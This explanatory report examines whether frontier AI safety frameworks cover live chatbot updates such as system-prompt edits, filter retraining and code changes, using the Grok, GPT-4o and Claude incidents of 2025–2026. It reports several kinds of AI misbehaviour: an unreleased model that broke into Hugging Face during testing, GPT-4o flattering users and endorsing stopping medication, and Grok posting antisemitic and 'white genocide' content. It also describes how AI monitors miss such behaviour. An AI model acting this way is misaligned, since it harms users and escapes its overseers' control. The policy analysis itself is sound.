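# Do frontier AI developers' safety frameworks cover system-prompt changes and fast deployment updates?

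## How a deployed chatbot is changed, and what a safety framework is

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok is a product that a company builds around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. Many of the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier AI developers, have published a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from those models. Severe risks here are risks of large-scale harm from mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI itself.

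Developers keep changing chatbots after launch. A live update is any change to a chatbot already in public use. Several well-known failures since February 2025 followed live updates, including Grok's antisemitic posts and ChatGPT's period of excessive flattery. Whether developers' safety frameworks cover a live update depends a good deal on which part of the product changed.

### The parts that can change

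Training sets the weights, the numbers inside the model. A developer can change a chatbot's weights without starting afresh by doing more post-training, which is further training of an existing model to shape its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Researchers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. Then the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model this way in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The update of April 2025 took two days to roll out, and the rollback (the return to the previous version) took about 24 hours. Users had little way of knowing about the update, because the model was still called GPT-4o and OpenAI,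 expecting a subtle change, had not announced it. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates. New weights can also arrive under a new name, which makes the change easy to notice. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026, its own dated entry and model identifier.

The system prompt is text that comes before the user's message and tells the model how to behave. The developer writes one for its own apps, and a business that builds a product on the model through the API, the interface for programmers, writes its own. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and apps start every conversation with a system prompt that provides current facts, like which models Anthropic offers, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic revises this prompt periodically,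 but the revisions do not apply to the API.

Editing a system prompt doesn't require retraining the model, so the edit takes as long as the company chooses to spend testing it. OpenAI pushed a new prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, before the slower rollback began on the Monday. An xAI employee once changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, according to a post by xAI's Igor Babuschkin that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Some prompts are public. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but doesn't publish the other versions. xAI has a public repository of Grok prompts, but Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025 did not appear in the repository's history.

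Filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check what goes into the model and what comes out. They have their own weights and are updated on their own schedule. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, a model whose biological knowledge the company considers dangerous if misused. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules on what to block, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests the new version cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. The company's own services switched on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with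 Fable 5*. For a while, then, the same model could have different filters depending on where a customer bought access.

Users of Fable 5 get a notice when a fallback happens, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. At launch, however, one safeguard changed answers without telling users. It was aimed at distillation, the use of a large model's outputs to train a smaller or competing one. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and made the fallback visible (WinBuzzer, 2026). The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

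Tools let the model search the web, open files or query other services. The developer's engineers add and remove tools, usually as an announced feature, and users can often switch them off. But the results a web search returns can change without any decision by the developer, because the web itself changes. According to xAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025), when Grok 4 was asked for its surname in July 2025, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about itself. xAI quickly responded by editing the system prompt.

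Memory, the store of details from a user's earlier conversations, changes with use. Users make most of these changes, often without thinking about it, and can usually inspect or delete some of the stored details. OpenAI has seen cases where memory worsened sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

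Ordinary software then assembles all of this, and users almost never see it. xAI writes its Grok prompts in Jinja, a template language that can include text only under certain conditions. In the Grok 3 template, which Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* reproduces, the lines about web search appear only if search is enabled, and a paragraph on memory appears only if memory is enabled. An engineer can therefore change the model's instructions without editing their wording. xAI traced Grok's worst episode, in July 2025, to a code update that pulled in "deprecated instructions" and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

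Such a fault can be hard to find. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to discard old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, so that users would spend less money when they resumed. A bug made the software discard old reasoning on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The same report also describes a change to a single setting. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium and told users in a dialog box, then reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. Neither change involved retraining the model.

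### One message through the system

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to put her savings into her brother's restaurant and asks what it thinks. The app sends her message to the company's servers, where code picks the right system prompt and fills in details such as the date. The code adds anything saved about her in memory, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and, at the end, her message. Special markers separate these pieces. The markers are part of the chat template, which Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* describes as formatting that developers add during fine-tuning so that the model can handle conversations.

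So the model receives one long text, and the user wrote only the last few lines. The model produces its reply piece by piece. If the reply includes a request to search, the code runs the search, appends the results and lets the model continue. Filters run alongside the model. On Fable 5, they check every request together with memory, search results and files, and they can block the reply before it begins or partway through.

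When the system prompt conflicts with what a user asks, the model's training determines which it tends to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public standard for how its models should behave, which assigns each instruction a level of authority. Neither users nor outside developers can override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. Tone and style are defaults that anyone may change.

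Now let someone at the company add two lines to the system prompt (the lines are invented):

> Be warm and supportive about the user's plans.
> Mention risks only if the user asks about them.

Before the edit, she might have got a warning that many restaurants fail and a suggestion to invest only what she can afford to lose. Afterwards, she is more likely to get congratulations and advice on drawing up a partnership agreement.

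A little notation makes plain what has happened. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $c$ for everything else in the text (memory, search results, earlier turns, her question) and $y$ for a possible reply. The model assigns each reply a probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, c).$$

The prompt edit replaces $s$ with $s'$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged, so the probabilities become $p_\theta(y \mid s', c)$. Post-training would give $p_{\theta'}(y \mid s, c)$, with new weights and the old prompt. The user sees only $y$ and cannot tell which change took place. Nobody can test a chatbot's weights on their own, because every test uses some $s$ and $c$, and a result under one prompt may not hold under another.

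Real edits can be just as short. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After complaints, the company ran a wider set of tests, and two models scored 3% lower on one of them. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The effect was small and concerned code quality rather than safety, but the instruction had been in public use for four days.

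### What a safety framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published frameworks. Details vary, but in a typical framework the developer names a few categories of severe risk, most commonly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each category, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

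The developer then assesses its models against the thresholds, typically before release and often also during training and afterwards. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must protect the weights better against theft and add safeguards against misuse. A safeguard may be training the model to refuse certain requests, a filter, or an instruction in the system prompt. Senior executives, a board, or an internal committee such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then decide whether to release the model, restrict it or stop. OpenAI's committee also approves the threat models behind the thresholds. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, while nine have capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and nine address how often to evaluate.

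Since filters and prompt instructions can be safeguards in this sense, a live update may alter severe risk and leave the model's abilities exactly as they were. Anthropic's own assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. How much of that help a member of the public can get depends on the biology filter, and this is the part that Anthropic retrained in August 2026. (By its account, it checked that the new filter would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests.)

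Developers usually address flattery, political slant and abuse in documents other than their safety frameworks. OpenAI, for example, describes its Preparedness Framework as dealing with risks from frontier capabilities, and its Model Spec as covering how models should behave across a wide range of situations. But the boundary varies by developer. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, NVIDIA's includes persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

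### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The following month, ahead of an international summit on AI safety, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) set out nine processes that a developer's safety policy might include. The first, "responsible capability scaling", already had the main features of the later frameworks: risk assessments, thresholds fixed in advance, specific measures for each threshold, and preparations to pause if the measures were not ready. The government stressed that none of the processes was mandatory.

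At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral AI, Inflection AI, 01.AI, Minimax, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories still without one.

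Developers revise their safety frameworks, so a claim about what a framework requires needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 onwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of twelve frameworks, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that matched the best current practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes some of these commitments legally binding.

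### When a framework covers a change

A framework can mention updates and still do nothing about a particular one. To find out whether it covers a given change to a live chatbot, one has to ask:

1. Does the change trigger an assessment? Frameworks attach assessments to trigger points, which are events or dates that call for a new one. A new model is the obvious event. An edited prompt, a retrained filter or a new search tool may or may not be one.
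2. Is the assessment compulsory? The UK government wrote in 2023 that developers "could" carry out new risk assessments after fine-tuning, or when a model gained access to tools. That names a trigger and obliges nobody.
3. Does the assessment look for the harm in question? OpenAI had safety tests in April 2025 that could block a ChatGPT update, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy.

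The framework covers the change, for that harm, only if all three answers are yes. The questions have to specify the harm because the answers for a single edit can differ from one harm to another. A framework might require a developer to check that two new lines in a prompt do not make help with a pathogen easier to extract, but not to check how those lines affect a user with savings and a brother.

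## Live updates that went wrong since February 2025

Between February 2025 and April 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to explain why a chatbot already in public use had begun to misbehave. Their explanations are the main evidence for what happened. xAI gave most of its account in short posts on X, while OpenAI and Anthropic published long postmortems. Outsiders could check parts of these accounts, usually by reading a system prompt or talking to staff.

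### Grok in February 2025

Around the time Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 3 model, an employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said the employee had not sought approval and had expected the edit to help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In a separate post, he said the employee used to work at OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".

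So nobody reviewed the edit before it reached the public. The reports say only that the block was brief, so it is unclear how long the edit stayed live. Users found the line because xAI let people read Grok's prompt, and the company removed it after they pointed it out. Babuschkin announced no new procedure. He thought the system was "working as it should", because keeping the prompt open had exposed the mistake.

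Babuschkin had a point, since users caught an edit that nobody at xAI had stopped. But they caught it after it had changed Grok's answers, and its wording made its purpose obvious. By contrast, an instruction to be warm about a user's plans would look harmless to most people who saw it. The text of the line is well attested because several users saw it, but the only evidence that one employee acted alone and that Musk had no part in it is Babuschkin's word.

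### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o that April changed the model's weights. For their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, its coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI released a version that staff called "HH". It combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI, each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own.

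One of them was a new reward signal, built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI gives some reward signals more influence than others. An invented example with two signals shows how a useful extra signal can do damage. Let $r_1$ be an answer's score on the main signal, $r_2$ its score with users, and $w$ the share of the total that depends on users, so that

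$$R = (1-w)\,r_1 + w\,r_2.$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. When $w = 0$, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.8 to 0.6. When $w = 0.3$, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.69 to 0.68, so training makes flattery more likely even though the main signal still accounts for most of the total. OpenAI's explanation is roughly similar. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

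The update went through a good deal of review. OpenAI's process at the time had four parts:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the new version to get a feel for it.
- Besides the blocking tests for malicious use, the safety evaluations covered answers to questions about suicide and health. Tests of hallucination and deception served more to track progress than to stop a release.
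- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

Two more checks applied only to some models. OpenAI tested "potentially frontier models" for the severe risks in its safety framework. It also had red teams, testers who try to make a model misbehave, examine frontier models and risky new products. OpenAI did not say in its postmortem whether the April update counted as potentially frontier, so it is unclear from that account whether anyone tested HH for severe risk.

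HH did well on the offline evaluations. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back each day. But in the spot checks, the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validate the user.

OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the discussion stayed out of the formal test results, which would mean that people inside the company had identified the right problem but the process had no place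 to record it.

OpenAI then released the update because its test results were good, despite the unease of a few experts. It later wrote that this "was the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but OpenAI hasn't said who authorised the release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists this among its open questions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other reported replies were more dangerous, such as one that supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI edited the prompt on Sunday night and then began the day-long rollback, which it paced to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had HH for about five days.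 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

The prompt edit has led to some confusion about the cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who posted that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". If he was right, the system message (another name for the system prompt) was part of the cause. Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the fix, which someone had extracted by tricking ChatGPT into revealing them. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line was not the cause, and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer.

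Interconnects also reported that the release contained new weights as well as a changed prompt. McLaughlin's post may mean that some part of the prompt worked badly with the new weights, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule that out. But the drop in sycophancy after the prompt edit is not evidence that the old prompt caused it. The better-supported reading is that retraining caused the sycophancy and the edit only masked it for a day or two.

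The version OpenAI restored was also flawed. It dated from late March and was known as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of those updates, but going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, was public for too short a time to account for most of them. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

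OpenAI had published a new version of its safety framework ten days before the release. Georgetown Law notes that this version no longer listed mass manipulation among the risks to assess before deployment. The old category probably would not have caught HH, since a test for propaganda might not detect a model that flatters one person at a time. OpenAI responded by changing its product review rather than the framework, and promised that problems of personality and behaviour could block a launch.

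### Grok on 14 May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on X. The edit directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's pay or a wrestling match then got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

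xAI did not name the person responsible. It did say that it had a code review process for prompt changes and that someone had circumvented it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, which reproduces the statement, points out that the company explained neither what exactly had changed nor how the edit got past the reviewers. xAI's failure in May was therefore one of change control, the rules on who may alter a live system and who must approve it. In February nobody had asked for approval, and it isn't clear that anyone had to.

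The replies went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users of X noticed immediately, because the bot was posting in public. Somebody deleted many of the replies, and xAI put the old prompt back. The company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published its explanation, in which it made three promises:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
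2. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems had missed.

The claim that a prompt edit was the cause has some independent support. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, without regard for side effects, would edit its prompt. Grok also generated a reply to a user blaming a "rogue employee" and, in a reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, the purported text of the edit. These replies are weak evidence, since chatbots readily make up such things. Only xAI's statement supports the claim that the edit was "unauthorized", and some people doubted it because Musk had often posted similar claims about South Africa and posted more the next day.

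xAI also blamed the edit for a different kind of answer. When a user later asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok expressed doubt about the accepted figure of six million, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. If xAI was right, an instruction about one political topic had affected another. It is a convenient explanation, though, and the company offered no test to support it.

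xAI had no final safety framework at this point. It had published a draft in February and, as Platformer noted, had just missed its own deadline for the finished version. The three promises were the company's only stated remedy.

### Grok on 7 and 8 July 2025

xAI changed Grok's instructions at least twice in the days before Grok's worst failure. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the company had openly told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. By 6 July, xAI had also told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The New York Times tested Grok under successive prompts and found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

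The other change was the code update that brought back deprecated instructions. xAI made it at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, in software that ran before Grok composed its reply, but did not say who was responsible or how the change was reviewed, if at all. The old instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, write like a human and keep things engaging. Engadget reports that xAI found these lines made Grok repeat the leanings of the thread it was replying to, including hate speech.

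Users saw the results within hours. PolitiFact describes a post in which Grok wrote that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in far-left activism. Other posts praised Hitler. According to a copy of xAI's thread on *groks instructies*, staff noticed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July, and the company switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 that afternoon. xAI therefore left the bot running for at least three hours after noticing the problem. The round-the-clock team it had promised in May either missed the problem overnight or did not get it stopped.

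To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed. They then deleted the old instruction set and ran additional end-to-end tests. xAI said it had also reorganised the system to prevent further abuse, and it published Grok's new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that the new prompt still told Grok always to assume bias in the media.

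xAI's May promises did little good here, because they dealt with edits to the prompt. The public could read the prompt files on GitHub, but the harmful lines came in through the code. A reviewer who approved every change to those files might never have seen them either. A rule about "prompt changes" therefore has to cover everything that can put text in front of the model, and xAI has published nothing to show that its rule did so in July.

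It is also uncertain how much the code update was to blame. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" directive on 8 July as well. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged toxic content. The timing favours xAI's explanation, since the directive was in place by 6 July and the worst posts came on 8 July, after the code update. But both sets of instructions encouraged similar behaviour, and xAI removed both at about the same time. Only the ablations could separate their effects, and xAI described the results without releasing them.

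Musk said instead that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that users had manipulated it. KnowTechie reports that the historian Angus Johnston disputed this, citing hateful posts that Grok had started without provocation. His examples are strong evidence that manipulation was not the full explanation, and they fit better with an instruction not to fear giving offence.

### The prompt changes to Grok 4 later that month

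xAI had just launched Grok 4 when users found that, on controversial subjects, it often looked up Musk's opinions before it answered. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that several users reproduced this, and that a question beginning "Who should one" instead of "Who do you" produced a longer answer with a range of sources. Nothing in the system prompt told Grok 4 to consult Musk. xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and then looked for its maker's.

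In this case xAI used prompt edits as the remedy. By 13 July it had added a note to the prompt saying that Grok should not take its preferences from its developers' public statements, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July it announced further edits. They told Grok 4 to rely on independent analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity, so that it would stop picking up memes about itself. Willison (2025) found the edits on GitHub and noticed that xAI soon added "even when asked" to one of them. xAI did not describe any tests of the new wording, but said it was monitoring the model and would adjust the prompt again if necessary.

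Publishing the prompts worked better here than it had a week earlier, because anyone could see what xAI had changed and on what day, and users could try the old questions again. But xAI was still relying on a few lines of text to restrain a tendency that, by its own account, came from the model. Grok might search for Musk's views again if an engineer later shortened the prompt or assembled it wrongly. The company's prompts were also already inconsistent. xAI had removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but Grok 4's prompt still allowed politically incorrect statements if Grok could support them well.

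### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes failures that began when engineers changed the software that runs Claude on the company's servers. Some users got worse answers for weeks, although nobody had edited a prompt or retrained a model.

On 5 August, a routing fault began sending some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to handle much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic across servers made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones, so the fault affected some people throughout a conversation. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at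 least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Meanwhile, from 25 August, a wrong setting on another group of servers made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code for choosing each next piece of text, deployed the same week, exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The fault sometimes made the software skip the most probable next piece of text. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, thinking they had solved the underlying problem. In the notation of the restaurant example, $\theta$, $s$ and $c$ all stayed the same, but the software sometimes chose replies as if the probabilities were different.

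Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then releases them to a small share of traffic first (a canary release). None of these steps caught the faults, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

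Engineers undid the faulty setting on 2 September and rolled back the new text-selection code on 4 and 12 September. They fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach Amazon's cloud until 18 September. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's status notices, which also list an earlier fault that affected the Opus 4 and 4.1 models for 56.5 hours. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the live systems and better tools for tracing users' complaints. Some users had suspected Anthropic of deliberately lowering quality to cope with demand. Anthropic denied ever doing so, and outsiders have no direct way to check.

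### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's programming assistant had a similar series of problems the next spring, and this time one of the causes was a prompt edit. The company had approved all the changes involved.

Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at the lower setting. Anthropic therefore knew the change would reduce intelligence but misjudged how much customers would mind. After they complained, the company added notices showing how to change the setting, but most customers kept the default until Anthropic raised it again.

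The bug that made Claude discard its old reasoning was hard to reproduce because two unrelated internal experiments helped hide it. One suppressed the bug in most of the sessions staff used for testing. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness. According to Anthropic, the instruction harmed coding in combination with other prompt changes, and engineers traced the harm to that line by ablation.

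Each change affected different customers at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problems in its tests or its staff's own use of the product. The company credited users who had sent specific examples. It promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to keep testing the prompt line by line, and to make prompt changes easier to audit. It also promised a trial period and gradual release for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, and said more staff would use the public version of the program.

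This is the most specific promise about prompt edits that any of the three companies made after a failure, but it applies to only one product and not to the prompts on Claude's website and apps. Anthropic did not mention its safety framework, unsurprisingly, since the complaints were about forgetfulness and poor code. But the bug would have been just as hard to trace if the text it discarded had been part of a safeguard.

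### The cases by cause

A framework that requires a new assessment only when a developer trains or retrains a model could cover the GPT-4o update but would miss every other live update in the table. Grok 4 has its own row because its fault was present at launch and the live updates were the fix.

| Cause | Case | Time in public use | What rests on the company's word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised edit | Grok, February 2025 | Brief; xAI gave no figure | Who added the line, and why. Users saw the line itself. |
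| Unauthorised edit | Grok, 14 May 2025 | Several hours | That the edit was unauthorised and bypassed review. CNBC reproduced the replies. |
| Authorised edit, unforeseen effect | Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | 4 days | The cause and the size of the effect |
| Authorised change of setting, effect underestimated | Claude Code's reasoning default, March 2026 | 34 days | The internal test results. Anthropic told users about the change. |
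| Code error | Grok, 7–8 July 2025 | 16 hours | That the code update was the cause. Open edits to the prompt may have contributed. |
| Code error | Claude's server faults, August–September 2025 | About a month for the longest, and longer on some clouds | All the technical causes. Users reported the symptoms. |
| Code error | Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | The technical cause. Users reported the symptoms. |
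| Retraining | GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 5 days | The part played by the new reward signal, in detail. Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirmed the outline with employees. |
| Fault present at launch, repaired by authorised edits | Grok 4, July 2025 | Days | Why the model looked for Musk's views. Users reproduced the searches and could read the edits. |

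## The view that existing frameworks already reach deployment updates

Defenders of the existing frameworks can accept every incident described above and still deny that any of them shows a gap in the frameworks. On this view, a safety framework exists to limit severe risks, and its clauses already require a developer to reassess whenever a change raises those risks, whether the change is to weights, a prompt or a filter. A framework that never mentions prompt edits may therefore still cover them.

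Frameworks often call for testing both before and after deployment, but METR stresses that each policy is unique, so whether a framework covers deployment updates depends on the wording of its clauses. OpenAI's and xAI's clauses are the obvious ones to check because those companies made the GPT-4o and Grok updates.

### OpenAI's two frameworks and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI released the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

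The newer Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The newer framework also lists harmful manipulation as a category of risk, while the Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to OpenAI's other policies.

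The older document, the Preparedness Framework, may soon be replaced. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), two events prompted the decision: OpenAI had found that its Astra model might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and during testing an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

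OpenAI appears not to have replaced its Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 by 18 November 2026, so that version is still the one to test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, rated Astra Critical and linked to the announcement of that version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework" for its training runs. The old levels were still in use on 5 November, when OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical where the previous one had been High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The news list on OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new framework between 7 October and 9 November.

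However, OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its written framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 November, says a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal deployment, and again to external deployment. This supports the view for retraining, since new weights presumably pass through all three stages before they reach the public. It offers less support for prompt edits, because a model already in public use has no further stage to enter, so editing its prompt would not trigger this kind of review.

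Monitoring is a better argument for this view. OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, and a monitor can catch bad behaviour whatever caused it. The newest kind, which Constantin describes, checks every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as one called Sol, and since 7 August has applied it whenever Astra uses tools. But this monitoring finds a problem after it has begun. It also wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. Many of the clauses on updates also depend on forecasts of risk, so they can fail in the same way when a forecast is wrong.

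### What the Preparedness Framework covers

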